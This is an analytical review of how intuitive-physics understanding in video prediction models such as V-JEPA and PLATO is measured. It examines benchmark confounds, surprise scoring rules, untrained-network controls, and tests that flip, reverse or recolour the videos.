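The original baselines did not benefit from this advantage, however. When a screen hid the change, the short-term network could make almost no use of information over time, and it still performed at chance. The advantage appears only if the most surprising frame falls where the videos differ. If the hardest thing to predict is the screen's movement, which is the same in all four videos, the maximum surprise is also the same. The arithmetic therefore shows only that a model could pass this way.

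*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) closes the gap with a stricter scoring rule. It uses IntPhys 2, which also has sets of four, and counts a set as correct only if both possible videos get a higher plausibility than both impossible ones. Under maximum scoring, the most surprising beginning or ending appears in one possible video and one impossible one, so a possible video always ties for the highest surprise and the set fails. Guessing also succeeds less often under this rule, since only one of the six ways to choose the top two of four videos is correct.

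### Counting objects before and after

A system can also pass the hidden object permanence test by comparing the number of objects before and after the screen goes up. Matching the videos doesn't cancel out this cue, because the score depends on the beginning and the ending together. The system needs some memory of earlier frames, but it needn't keep track of any particular object. It could just compare the total area of object-coloured pixels.

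Riochet and colleagues partly guarded against this with scenes that contain two violations. In one, an object vanishes behind a screen and later returns, so the object count goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1, and the first and last frames match. They suspect that some people missed these violations by comparing only the start with the end. A system that recounts the objects every time a screen drops would still detect the violations.

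*X-VoE* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes a test in which simply comparing counts gives the wrong answer. A wall stands in the scene from the start, two cubes fall behind it, and when it lifts there are three cubes. This is possible because the third cube could have been there all along. In another version, the wall first comes down in front of a visibly empty floor. Three cubes then fall behind it, and when it lifts there are fewer than three, which is impossible. A system has to consider what could have been behind the wall, which it can't determine from the count alone.

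### Matching neighbouring frames as well

Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, went a step further than IntPhys by matching the transitions between frames. Their Physical Concepts dataset has 5,000 sets of four videos for each of five concepts: continuity, directional inertia, object persistence, solidity and unchangeableness (objects keep properties such as shape and colour). In most sets, the two possible videos share a frame, for example when a curtain covers everything. The impossible videos switch from one possible video to the other at that frame. Every pair of neighbouring frames in the possible videos therefore also occurs in the impossible ones.

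The cancellation argument now covers jumps too. Let g be any score for a pair of neighbouring frames, and let a video's surprise be the sum

g(frame 1, frame 2) + g(frame 2, frame 3) + …

The possible and impossible videos contribute the same terms, so their totals are equal. Piloto and colleagues add up the prediction errors over all the frames of a video, so they also avoid the problem with the maximum. As a check, they replaced their model's predictor with one that repeats the current frame, and report that this revealed no systematic bias in the videos.

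This matching can leave in cues that span three frames. In the directional inertia videos, a ball rolls at an angle into a heavy block. In the possible videos it bounces off to the other side, as a billiard ball would, and in the impossible ones it goes back the way it came. Each step of the return path also occurs in a possible video, but a system could identify the impossible one by checking whether the ball is back where it was two frames earlier, which requires no knowledge of angles or collisions.

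Their own model, PLATO (Physics Learning through Auto-encoding and Tracking Objects), represents a scene as separate objects. A perception network turns each object into a list of 16 numbers. A second network, which has a memory for each object and computes how the objects affect one another, predicts the numbers for the next frame. The model then converts its prediction back into an image, and the difference from the real frame is its surprise. For comparison, Piloto and colleagues trained a "flat" model that describes the whole scene with a single list of 128 numbers, as many as PLATO's eight object slots hold together. Accuracy here is the share of sets in which the impossible videos have the higher total surprise, averaged over five training runs:

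| Concept | PLATO | Flat model |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 89.1% | 70.5% |
| Directional inertia | 72.7% | 69.4% |
| Solidity | 71.9% | 50.3% |
| Object persistence | 67.8% | 50.9% |
| Unchangeableness | 65.6% | 49.3% |

The flat model did well only on continuity, where a pillar briefly hides the ball, and on directional inertia, where nothing hides it. Its results on both varied widely between training runs, and its average on inertia was not significantly above chance. PLATO was above chance on all five concepts. Neither single frames nor neighbouring pairs of frames can explain that result.

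PLATO had a large advantage, however. The researchers gave it the outline of every object and matched the outlines from frame to frame, although tracking objects is part of what these tests are supposed to measure. This information was not enough by itself, because a version with an untrained prediction network averaged 50.4 per cent. Still, the result shows what a model can learn about objects that have already been identified for it.

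Without further training, PLATO also reached 96.5 and 79.0 per cent on two kinds of drawbridge video from another dataset, ADEPT. Those videos are not matched frame by frame, so the scores are better evidence that PLATO works on unfamiliar objects than that it does so without relying on low-level cues.

### Why only possible events belong in the training set

The IntPhys training set contains 15,000 videos of possible events and none of impossible ones. If it included unlabelled impossible events, a model would learn to predict them too, and they would become less surprising. If it included labelled ones, a model could learn any difference between the two groups, such as the switch in image noise, without needing any expectations about objects.

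*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) scored 360 IntPhys videos by the largest change between consecutive frames, measured in a compressed version of each video. These scores, the simplest in the paper, reached exactly 50.0 per cent on pairs, both for the whole picture and for single cells of a 4 × 4 grid. A linear classifier trained on labelled videos reached 77.9 per cent using only the sizes of such changes in the grid. Frame changes therefore carried usable information about which videos were impossible, but it took labelled examples to find it.

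Training only on possible events creates a different problem, because the model may be surprised by anything it hasn't seen before. An impossible video may end with an arrangement of objects that never occurred in training, and the model would react to that ending even if it retained nothing from the beginning. *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2018), the forerunner of Physical Concepts, dealt with this by adding control videos to the training set that look like parts of the impossible videos but obey physics. In its continuity test, for example, a ball rolls behind two pillars and fails to appear in the gap between them. In the matching control video, a large block fills the gap and hides the ball, so the ball is visible in exactly the same places as in the impossible video.

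After training on 100,000 ordinary examples and 100,000 controls for each concept, their model's average surprise was higher for the impossible videos for all five concepts in that dataset, although the difference varied a lot from pair to pair. When they trained one model on all five concepts together, the effect disappeared for containment, the expectation that an object in a container moves along with it. They also tested videos with a third pillar, which had not appeared in training. The model trained only on continuity still had higher surprise for the impossible videos, but for the jointly trained model the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

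Researchers sometimes have good reason to use labelled impossible videos. Joseph and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a frozen model's internal features, on labelled IntPhys pairs. Such a probe can show that the features contain enough information to separate possible from impossible videos, but not that the impossible ones would have surprised the model, because the probe learned the distinction from the labels.

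## What did V-JEPA's 98 per cent on IntPhys show?

PLATO learned from simulated videos made for the purpose, and its designers gave it the outline of every object. V-JEPA is a general-purpose model that learned from internet videos of activities such as cooking and basketball, without being given object outlines. In February 2025, Garrido and colleagues reported that it picked out the impossible video in 98 per cent of IntPhys pairs. It scored 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab. They concluded that a model can come to understand intuitive physics just by predicting learned features, without built-in knowledge of objects.

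That conclusion is relevant to an old debate about whether infants are born with systems for representing objects. Micha Heilbron, a cognitive scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that it was compelling that this kind of physics can be learned at all, without "all these innate priors".

The 98 per cent comes from a small public set of 360 videos, with 60 pairs for each of the three properties. On the much larger private test set, V-JEPA's pairwise error was below 0.3 per cent for each property, and it matched or beat the people who had taken the same test. It did much worse when possible and impossible videos were compared across different scenes instead of in matched pairs. This absolute error was between 19 and 30 per cent. For breaks in continuity behind a screen, it was 44 per cent, not far from guessing.

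### Learning to fill in hidden regions

V-JEPA learns by filling in large blocks hidden from three-second clips, and each block stays in the same place throughout. Training minimizes the same error that researchers later use as the surprise score, so a high score means that a network trained on ordinary footage filled in the video poorly.

The exact training task mattered little. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered IntPhys accuracy by only about 5 points, and also hiding the last quarter of each clip, which is closer to predicting the future, did not help. The choice of videos mattered more. Training only on Something-Something, which has short clips of actions such as throwing or uncovering an object, left the model almost at chance. Training only on instructional videos worked best, and 128 hours of them were enough for more than 70 per cent accuracy on every property.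 Something-Something has about 200,000 clips of a few seconds each, which is more than 128 hours, so its size can't explain the failure. Garrido and colleagues do not identify what the instructional videos have that the short clips lack.

### Why test untrained networks?

An untrained network still turns frames into numbers that vary with brightness, edges and movement, so researchers can compute a surprise score for it in the usual way. If the impossible videos in a benchmark contained more movement than the possible ones, the network might well make larger errors on them and pass the test. Because the network has learned nothing, any accuracy above 50 per cent must come from the videos, the network's design or the scoring.

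For the comparison with their 20 untrained networks, Garrido and colleagues used a smaller V-JEPA than the one that scored 98 per cent, trained it five times on instructional videos, and averaged the results. These are the properties on which training made a statistically significant difference:

| Benchmark | Property | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7% | 51.4% |
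| IntPhys | Continuity | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| IntPhys | Shape constancy | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| InfLevel-lab | Object permanence | 72.1% | 52.5% |

Training brought no significant gain on colour constancy, solidity or collision in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel-lab.

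V-JEPA's failures on InfLevel-lab are weak evidence about how well it models physics, because those tests depend on an earlier clip that shows, for example, whether a cup has a bottom, and the model's memory doesn't extend that far back. The collision result is more informative because the violation, a ball staying still when another ball hits it, happens within a single short event. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions are too rare in the training videos, or that the model's frame rate is too low to capture them.

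Among GRASP's properties, the model did best on support and gravity, which are also the ones where a tendency to predict downward motion would help most. A model could predict that an object pushed off a platform will fall because it represents the missing platform, or because things in videos usually go down once they start to tip. An untrained network has no such tendency. It can respond to how much something moves, but not to whether the movement is unusual. The untrained control therefore rules out biases that random features can pick up, but not anything the trained network learned from video, including typical speeds and directions.

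VideoMAEv2, the pixel prediction model, partly fills this gap because it also learned from natural video. It scored only slightly above the untrained networks, so exposure to video is evidently not enough by itself. But pixel errors depend so much on texture that VideoMAEv2 might have learned the same regularities of motion without its score reflecting them.

### What the supplement says about bias

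The supplement to the V-JEPA paper describes IntPhys as the most carefully curated of the three benchmarks and attributes some of the variation in GRASP scores to biases in GRASP's design.

The clearest example of bias in Garrido and colleagues' paper is one they created themselves. To remove the need for the earlier clip in InfLevel-lab, they relabelled the videos as though every cup had a bottom. V-JEPA's accuracy rose considerably, but so did that of the untrained networks. Without that comparison, the rise could have been mistaken for a better measurement of physical understanding. In the gravity videos now labelled possible, an object drops into a cup and nothing more happens, while in those labelled impossible, it falls through and bounces on the table. The bounce is harder to predict whether or not a model expects the cup to have a bottom, so Garrido and colleagues advise caution in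 interpreting the higher scores.

The choice of context length is a less obvious source of inflated scores. Keeping the best of five lengths, as the researchers did on GRASP and InfLevel-lab, raises a score even if the model is only guessing. GRASP has 128 pairs per test, so the standard deviation of a guesser's score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 128) = 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points

With random guessing, the best of five independent scores would average about 55 per cent. The five real scores come from the same videos and are not independent, so picking the best adds less than that, and less again for properties with several tests. It could still explain part of the untrained networks' 54 to 55 per cent on GRASP, if their context lengths were also chosen as the best of five. On IntPhys, where the researchers did not have to choose a length, untrained networks stayed within two points of chance.

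Selection might add a few points to both columns of the table, but it can't explain the largest gaps, which are 40 points on support and 35 on continuity.

### Flips and reversals

V-JEPA might have learned what natural motion looks like without learning any physics, and comparing it with untrained networks would not rule this out. This objection motivated the flips and reversals that Hu and colleagues presented in a conference poster in May 2026.

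| Change | Effect on the physics | Expected if V-JEPA understands physics | GRASP | IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right flip | None | No surprise | No surprise | Surprise |
| Up-down flip | Gravity pulls upwards | Surprise | Surprise | No surprise |
| Time reversal | Events with gravity or momentum run backwards | Surprise | Surprise | No surprise |

Hu and colleagues concluded that the mixed results weaken earlier claims that a model can learn basic physics from video alone. The abstract gives only the direction of each effect, so any of these entries could reflect a tiny but consistent difference.

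### Do the changes keep the motion statistics?

They keep the speeds but not the directions. Suppose that an object in free flight has horizontal velocity v_x and vertical velocity v_y, with upward counted as positive, and that gravity gives it an acceleration of −g. The three changes have these effects:

| Version | Horizontal velocity | Vertical velocity | Vertical acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
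| Original | v_x | v_y | −g |
| Left-right flip | −v_x | v_y | −g |
| Up-down flip | v_x | −v_y | +g |
| Time reversal | −v_x | −v_y | −g |

A left-right flip changes only the horizontal direction of motion, and things in natural video move left about as often as right. The other two changes both turn falling into rising, so a model that had learned only that things tend to move downwards would produce the GRASP results.

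The last column also shows that time reversal does not reverse gravity. A ball dropped from rest is moving down at 9.8 metres per second after one second. In the reversed video, it starts upwards at that speed and slows to a stop, as a thrown ball does. A reversed video is implausible only if it shows an irreversible process running backwards, such as a ball at rest on the floor leaping up with nothing pushing it, or a rolling ball speeding up when friction should slow it down. Hu and colleagues treat videos with gravity or momentum as implausible when reversed, which is too broad.

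A ball tossed from one hand to another at the same height would make a cleaner test. The ball rises for as long as it falls, so turning the video upside down leaves its speeds and the share of upward motion unchanged. The path, however, dips and then climbs instead of arching. Reversing the video gives an ordinary toss in the other direction. A model that had learned about gravity should give a high surprise score to the upside-down toss but not to the reversed one. Upside-down surroundings could also raise the score, so the background would have to be plain.

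The left-right flip has a further problem. Garrido and colleagues' training settings include random horizontal flips, so their models saw mirrored clips throughout training. If Hu and colleagues tested a model trained this way, its lack of surprise at mirrored GRASP videos is expected whether or not it learned any physics. Its surprise at mirrored IntPhys videos is then very hard to explain, because neither knowledge of physics nor a habit of expecting certain motions predicts it. The surprise may come from a left-right difference in the IntPhys scenes, such as the lighting, or from the way the altered videos were made.

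### How a video shows the direction of time

Pickup, Pan and colleagues (2014), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time*, tested whether reversal leaves traces in low-level motion by training a classifier to tell whether a video was playing forwards or backwards. The classifier sorted small patches of the picture by their movement into 4,000 types and counted how often each type occurred, without representing objects. It was right for 90, 77 and 75 per cent of the test videos in three separate splits of 180 YouTube clips, which were chosen because their physics seemed to show the direction of time.

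The most useful patches included the plume from a steam train, which spreads as it rises, and a splash of water closing up again in a reversed clip. Pickup and colleagues also filmed 13 clips of rolling and colliding tennis balls, using a camera that compressed each frame separately so that compression could not reveal the direction of playback. The classifier got 12 of them right. Local motion patterns therefore change under reversal even in scenes with only balls on a floor. The training procedure relied on the same asymmetry, giving mirrored copies of a video the same label as the original and reversed copies the opposite label.

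A model can also detect reversal from traces of how a video was filmed and compressed. Wei, Lim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Using the Arrow of Time*, trained a neural network on the same task, using only the movement between frames as input. It reached 98 per cent accuracy on a well-known set of human action videos. But nearly half of those videos had black borders in which compression had left a faint flicker, and the flicker looked different when played backwards. Blanking the borders lowered accuracy to 90 per cent. The network had also learned the habits of camera operators, such as zooming in. In videos that the researchers could stabilize, removing the camera movement lowered accuracy from 88 to 75 per cent.

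They also tested whether ordinary video compression revealed the direction of time, and found almost no effect. After they cleaned a much larger collection of videos, their network still reached 81 per cent, the same as people. Its cues included falling water and people walking. So the original score was partly due to artefacts, but much of the rest came from real regularities of motion.

Camera operators' habits, such as zooming in, are unlikely to explain V-JEPA's surprise at reversed GRASP videos, because a simulator made the videos. It is still a good explanation that V-JEPA learned which way things usually move.

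Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *YoCausal*, tried to separate that sense of direction from an understanding of causes. They tested 13 video generators on 1,232 real videos played forwards and backwards. They added the same noise to both versions and used each model's error in estimating that noise as its surprise score, since these generators learn to remove noise from video. Several models had higher errors on the reversed version clearly more often than chance, but some did so in fewer than half of the pairs.

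Xie and colleagues then used a vision-language model to divide the videos into those with an obvious cause and effect, such as a hammer shattering a vase, and those without, such as a car cruising. A model that understands causes should detect reversal more often in the first group. HunyuanVideo and two versions of LTX-Video were among the best at detecting reversal overall, but did poorly on this comparison. This is good evidence that a model can be sensitive to the direction of time without being especially sensitive to causes.

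The opposite inference, that a large difference between the groups shows an understanding of causes, is weaker. As a check, Xie and colleagues showed that the two groups have almost the same distribution of motion magnitudes. But reversing a video leaves those magnitudes unchanged, so the check doesn't rule out cues from the direction of motion. In a reversed video of a shattering vase, the fragments come back together, and a model could detect this from local motion alone, much as the classifier of Pickup and colleagues detected the reversed splash.

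### Is there enough gravity in IntPhys?

IntPhys doesn't test gravity or inertia, and none of its three principles depends on the direction of time. An object that vanishes in a forward video appears from nowhere in the reversed one, and both are impossible. In Riochet and colleagues' matched sets, reversing the impossible video 1→2 gives the other impossible video, 2→1, while 1→1 and 2→2 remain possible. The screen's movement up and back down also looks much the same in either direction, and in a third of the scene types the objects don't move at all.

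For many IntPhys videos, then, a perfect model of physics should not register surprise when the video is reversed. People also have trouble telling which way this kind of motion is playing. In *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025), ten participants judged whether everyday clips were playing forwards or backwards. They were right 61 per cent of the time for back-and-forth motion, and 81 to 85 per cent for other kinds, such as falling.

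By contrast, Jassim and colleagues count five of GRASP's 16 tests as involving gravity and four as involving inertia, with some tests counted in more than one category. Reversals and up-down flips should have a larger effect on GRASP, so part of the difference between the two benchmarks comes from their content and not from V-JEPA.

This defence has limits. IntPhys also has moving objects. Joseph and colleagues, who used the benchmark in their work on V-JEPA 2, show an impossible clip in which a ball reverses course in mid-flight. The up-down flip is a bigger problem for V-JEPA. It makes even a static scene implausible, since an object resting on the floor now appears to hang from the ceiling. A model that predicts that unsupported objects will fall should react to that, but V-JEPA did not.

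### An effect of learning or knowledge of physics?

The claim that V-JEPA learned something relevant from ordinary video still holds. On IntPhys, its accuracy was more than 30 points higher than that of untrained networks of the same design, on videos matched so that single frames could not help. The flip experiment does not contradict this, since it tests only what the model learned.

The evidence does not support the claim that V-JEPA learned physics in general. The trained networks did no better than untrained ones on collisions and solidity, where the outcome depends on how two objects interact. Their successes on support and gravity could come from predicting downward motion, and the GRASP flips can't rule that out because they change the direction of motion along with the physics.

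There is better support than the flip experiment suggests for a narrower claim, that V-JEPA keeps some record of objects while they are out of sight. Hu and colleagues' objection to teleportation does not apply to hidden changes of shape, such as a cube turning into a ball behind a screen, because these involve no visible jump. On the private test set, the largest V-JEPA model made no pairwise errors on these changes, and its error on hidden changes in permanence and continuity was below 0.6 per cent. A preference for certain speeds or directions can't explain these results, because the model has to relate the end of each video to its beginning.

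Villar-Corrales and colleagues later found a change in image noise in the impossible IntPhys videos, which could explain this result even if V-JEPA keeps no record of the hidden object. Untrained networks scored near chance, so the noise does not affect random features much, but a trained encoder may be more sensitive to it, or may have learned to ignore it. Scores also fell on the more realistic IntPhys 2, which is another reason for caution about how far any memory for hidden objects extends.

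## Does a model's surprise follow the violation or something else in the video?

V-JEPA did best on GRASP's support and gravity videos, where a model could succeed just by expecting things to fall. In November 2026, Hristov and colleagues published an experiment that separates this expectation from knowledge of support. They simulated a sphere dropping towards a small platform that is either solid or split by a gap. The sphere then either stops at the platform's height or falls to a second platform below.

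| Platform | Sphere stops | Sphere falls |
|---|---|---|
| Solid | Possible | Impossible |
| Gap | Impossible | Possible |

A stopping sphere follows the same path over either platform, and so does a falling one. A system that uses only the path will therefore be right for one platform and wrong for the other.

The researchers made 256 versions of the scene, varying the size, colour and starting position of the sphere and the position of the camera. They gave V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, the first second of each video and measured its error over the next three. The sphere reached the platform about a fifth of a second into the predicted part. On average, the error was higher when the sphere stopped, whichever platform was under it:

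| Platform | Stopping minus falling | Impossible minus possible |
|---|---|---|
| Solid | +0.0067 | −0.0067 |
| Gap | +0.0069 | +0.0069 |

Two videos with the same platform begin with the same frames, so the model makes the same prediction for both. On average, that prediction was closer to the video in which the sphere falls, even when a solid platform was in the way.

These numbers also give a rough measure of how much the platform mattered. If the model's errors reflected support, the middle column would be negative for the solid platform and positive for the gap, but it differs by only 0.0002 between them. When the researchers shifted the colours of the whole video, the value was 0.0078 for the solid platform and 0.0075 for the gap, a small change in the wrong direction. Each average is uncertain by about ±0.0007, so there is no sign that the platform affected the comparison.

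A benchmark with only one of the platforms would have given a very misleading result. A randomly chosen impossible video had a higher error than a randomly chosen possible one 88 per cent of the time over the gap, but 8 per cent of the time over the solid platform. The original V-JEPA did well on GRASP's support videos and poorly on its solidity videos, which fits the same pattern, but this is only suggestive because both the model and the scenes were different.

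The experiment does not identify which aspect of stopping raises the error. It could be the sudden halt, or the sphere staying in the middle of the picture for almost three seconds. The solid and split platforms also differ in appearance, in their shadows and in how much of the sphere they hide. Hristov and colleagues add that they tested a single type of scene with few cameras and colours, and that their result does not show that the model lacks physical knowledge. A simple classifier trained on the same model's internal features could tell possible from impossible IntPhys 2 videos 58 per cent of the time, a little better than chance. The surprise score put possible and impossible events in the wrong order for half of the scenes, perhaps because the model represents support but its prediction error doesn't reflect it, or perhaps because it never registered such a small gap.

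### One threshold for both platforms

Hristov and colleagues also tested the score on single videos. They chose the threshold that worked best on 24 separate versions of the scene, then applied it unchanged to the other 256.

| Platform | False alarms | Missed violations | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | 100% | 45.7% | 27.1% |
| Gap | 37.9% | 0.8% | 80.7% |
| Both | 69% | 23.2% | 53.9% |

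The threshold classified every sphere that landed on the solid platform and stayed there as impossible. Accuracy was much worse than chance over the solid platform, but good results over the gap brought overall accuracy slightly above chance.

Shifting the hue at the start of the predicted part widened the difference in accuracy between the platforms, raising accuracy to 85.7 per cent over the gap and lowering it to 17.2 per cent over the solid platform.

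### Still frames and changed colours

If surprise measured physical events, it should be low for a video in which nothing happens. Hristov and colleagues tested this with a smaller V-JEPA 2 model on 192 videos from Physion++, a benchmark about hidden properties such as mass. They cut the videos into 5,177 windows of 16 frames and compared the model's error on each window with its error on frozen copies that repeat the window's first, middle or last frame. The error was on average 0.028 higher on the frozen copies. In a typical video, 84 per cent of the windows had an error no higher than the average for their frozen copies.

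This isn't always a mistake, because repeating a frame of a domino halfway through its fall leaves the domino hanging at an angle, which is impossible. But in an earlier check on ten other videos, six contained a window with high error even though almost nothing moved in the original. Across 273 windows, error tended to rise with the amount of visible change (r = 0.60), so it partly measures visible motion.

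The second control changed the colours without affecting what the objects do. Shifting the hue throughout a window lowered the error by 0.0031, and darkening the whole window by a fifth lowered it by 0.0027. Applying the changes to only the last four frames had no clear effect on average, though the pattern for hue was different in the collision videos.

A high surprise score would be reasonable for an object that changes colour halfway through a video, because objects are expected to keep their properties, but an object that has been orange from the start doesn't violate that expectation.

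These controls show that appearance and static content affect the score, but not that the score misclassifies physical events, because the Physion++ videos contain no labelled violations. The scoring code also passes all 16 frames through the encoder before selecting the context, so information about the target frames can reach the predictor. Hristov and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using the comparison with still frames to measure the effect of motion.

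### Wrong actions and wrong colours

Models that also take an agent's action as input allow a cleaner test, in which the video stays the same and only the action changes. Hristov and colleagues ran this test on LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM. The last two predict the features of a frozen image encoder. In the main task, PushT, a blue agent pushes a grey T-shaped block.

When the researchers gave the models the opposite of the action that had produced the video, the average error rose for all three. The models therefore do use the action. But changing the colours raised the error more. These are the figures for DINO-WM:

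| Change | Error before | Error after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recolouring a still scene | 0.062 | 0.112 | 0.050 |
| Reversing the action in a moving scene | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.003 |

Recolouring increased the model's error 16 times as much as the wrong action did. The final error was still higher for the wrong action (0.222) than for recolouring (0.112), because the moving scene was harder to predict to begin with. For JEPA-WM, recolouring increased the error by 0.017 and the wrong action by 0.003.

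The two interventions were matched by how much they changed the picture, but that doesn't make them equally predictable or equally relevant to the task. In PushT, colour identifies the objects. Painting the block the agent's shade of blue produced a higher LeWorldModel error than painting it an orange equally different from its original colour in 233 of 256 episodes. Sensitivity to colour could therefore reflect useful information about which object is which. The action test is also limited, because a model can respond to actions without making its largest errors on impossible events, and none of these videos contained an impossible event.

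### When does the error rise?

Tracking a surprise score through a video can also help show what drives it. Bordes and colleagues did this for V-JEPA with one IntPhys 2 scene, which they rendered several times with small random differences. The model's prediction error fell while only the screen was moving, then rose when a ball entered and sped up. When the ball should have reappeared, the error was no higher in the impossible videos than in the possible ones. They suggest that the model could not use information from almost 200 frames earlier, although its context was long enough to include it.

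*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* plots the surprise of three V-JEPA models on two IntPhys 2 pairs, one that all three classified correctly and one that all three got wrong. In both pairs, surprise rose and fell in nearly the same way for the possible and the impossible video. Each model's answer depends on a slight difference between the two videos' average surprise, so noise can easily change it.

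In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) report a more extreme result from filmed magic tricks. They compared V-JEPA 2's error with the moments that people found surprising, such as an object leaving a closed hand. Across three datasets and six ways of reading out the error, it always followed the amount of motion and never the surprising moments. But the films have no matched versions showing physically possible events, so ordinary hand movements could hide a real but smaller response to the trick. Xie and Alanwar recognized that the model might lack the expectation or that their method might measure it poorly, and they designed a more direct test of what the model predicts for a hidden object.

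### Scoring only the violation

To keep errors from elsewhere in the video out of the score, Xu and Cai compare errors only where the violation is visible:

1. Find the first frame in which the object looks different in the possible and impossible videos.
2. From that frame on, mark the pixels that belong to the object in one video but not in the other. If a ball vanishes, the marked area is the shape of the missing ball.
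3. Mark every patch of the model's input that overlaps these pixels. V-JEPA processes frames in twos, so a patch counts if it overlaps the marked area in either frame.
4. Average the prediction error over the marked patches, and subtract the possible video's average from the impossible one's. A positive difference is a correct answer.

Xu and Cai tested four V-JEPA models, including a small one that they trained on BabyView, a collection of head-camera videos from young children. They compared local and whole-video judgements on 150 pairs from Physical Concepts, using a checkpoint from early in that model's training:

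| | Local judgement correct | Local judgement wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-video judgement correct | 47 | 19 |
| Whole-video judgement wrong | 24 | 60 |

The whole-video and local scores led to different judgements on 43 pairs, or 28.7 per cent, so the choice of region can change a verdict. But the model didn't detect violations reliably with either score. It was right on only 44 per cent of the pairs with the whole-video score and 47 per cent with the local one. Two unrelated scores with these accuracies would disagree about half the time, which is more often than these two did.

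For a similar model trained on SAYCam, another set of children's head-camera videos, accuracy on continuity fell from about 80 per cent with the whole-video score to 54 per cent with the local one. Most of its apparent success therefore depended on prediction errors outside the marked region. A much larger V-JEPA model did better on continuity with the local score, rising from about 68 to 73 per cent. The two large models also kept fairly high accuracy on unchangeableness with the local score. On directional inertia, all four models scored below 50 per cent with both methods.

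Agreement between the two scores is not a sign of understanding either. For the BabyView model, agreement was about 89 per cent before training, fell to 59 per cent after 12,000 steps, and returned to 89 per cent by the end. Over the same period, the local difference grew on pairs where both scores were correct, but accuracy on Physical Concepts stayed near 50 per cent.

Local scoring has its own weaknesses. V-JEPA's encoder combines information from across the picture, so a missing ball can alter the features of patches that show only the floor. The local score would leave out errors in those patches, even though they may be real responses to the violation. The marked region also contains an object in one video and background in the other. If objects are harder for the model to predict than floors, it will tend to be right when an object appears from nowhere and wrong when one vanishes.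 Matched sets with both kinds of violation would cancel this bias, but individual pairs would not.

### What does the model predict behind the screen?

Xie and Alanwar also restricted their comparison to one region, but they looked at the prediction while the object was hidden. They created pairs of simple scenes in which a ball either continues along a row or vanishes. The model received everything except the strip where the ball would be, and had to predict the features of that strip. They then checked whether the prediction was closer to the features of a strip with the ball or without it:

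e = (distance to "no ball" − distance to "ball") / distance between the two

A positive e means that the prediction is closer to the version with the ball. For one V-JEPA 2 model, e was positive in 92 per cent of 60 scenes in the first time step after the ball was hidden, but in none about a quarter of a second later. When the ball had stopped moving before it was hidden, e was still positive in an average of 41 per cent of scenes from half a second onwards, compared with at most 7 per cent in control scenes that never contained a ball.

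The abrupt drop exaggerates the change in the model's prediction. The average e moved only from +0.014 to −0.030, and the prediction stayed closer to the ball than in the control scenes for the full 3.5 seconds. The result also depends on how much of the rest of the picture is visible. When Xie and Alanwar hid 90 per cent of it, as in V-JEPA's training, the same model kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but two other sizes of the model still lost it within 0.3 seconds.

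The model that lost the moving ball so quickly scored 84.2 per cent on IntPhys. Further training on scenes in which a ball enters a box raised its score to 93.3 per cent, and the share of scenes in which it predicted the ball when the box opened rose from 5 to 100 per cent. But training on similar scenes without boxes also improved the IntPhys score, so the IntPhys gain can't be credited to better predictions about hidden objects.

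This weakens the case that V-JEPA succeeded on hidden events in IntPhys by keeping a record of the objects. It doesn't rule that out, because Xie and Alanwar tested a later version of the model on simple artificial scenes, and they found that some trace of the ball remained.

### Teleporting and recolouring

Two studies of action-based models compare surprise at a physical change with surprise at a visual one, and reach more favourable conclusions. *LeWorldModel* teleported or suddenly recoloured objects in three simulated tasks: PushT, moving an agent between two rooms (TwoRoom), and moving a cube with a robot arm. Teleportation significantly raised LeWorldModel's error in all three (p < 0.01), while recolouring had a smaller, non-significant effect. Two comparison models, PLDM and DINO-WM, reacted to both changes in the first two tasks but did not react consistently to either in the cube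 task. The paper concludes that LeWorldModel is more sensitive to physical than to visual changes.

Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Actions from One State*, repeated the comparison with their own model, Fork-JEPA. It has the same basic design as LeWorldModel, but part of its training data comes from returning the simulator to an earlier state and trying a different action. The model learns to predict the difference between the two outcomes. They argue that a model trained this way should be better at recognizing changes that no action could cause, such as teleportation. These are the average errors over 100 events per task:

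| Task | Model | No change | Recoloured | Teleported | Teleported / recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | LeWorldModel | 0.07 | 1.55 | 2.06 | 1.3 |
| TwoRoom | Fork-JEPA | 0.01 | 0.43 | 3.20 | 7.5 |
| PushT | LeWorldModel | 0.01 | 0.77 | 1.94 | 2.5 |
| PushT | Fork-JEPA | 0.01 | 0.58 | 2.00 | 3.4 |
| Cube | LeWorldModel | 0.004 | 0.60 | 1.12 | 1.9 |
| Cube | Fork-JEPA | 0.003 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 3.0 |

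Fork-JEPA had the higher ratio in every task, which supports the claim that its training made teleportation stand out more. LeWorldModel's results were worse than in the original study. In TwoRoom, recolouring raised its error more than twentyfold, to three quarters of the error for teleportation. Differences in procedure may explain some of the discrepancy. In PushT, for example, Wu and colleagues recoloured the goal area, while the original study recoloured the block.

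The ratio also depends on the size of the two changes. Moving an object across a room alters the picture in two places, while recolouring it alters one, and a longer jump or a subtler colour change would probably raise the ratio. Hristov and colleagues compared shifting an object upwards by a quarter of its diameter with a strong change of hue, and found no clear difference in V-JEPA 2's error. Their pilot had only eight scenes, so it can't establish that the two changes have equal effects, but it shows why a test needs physical changes of several sizes.

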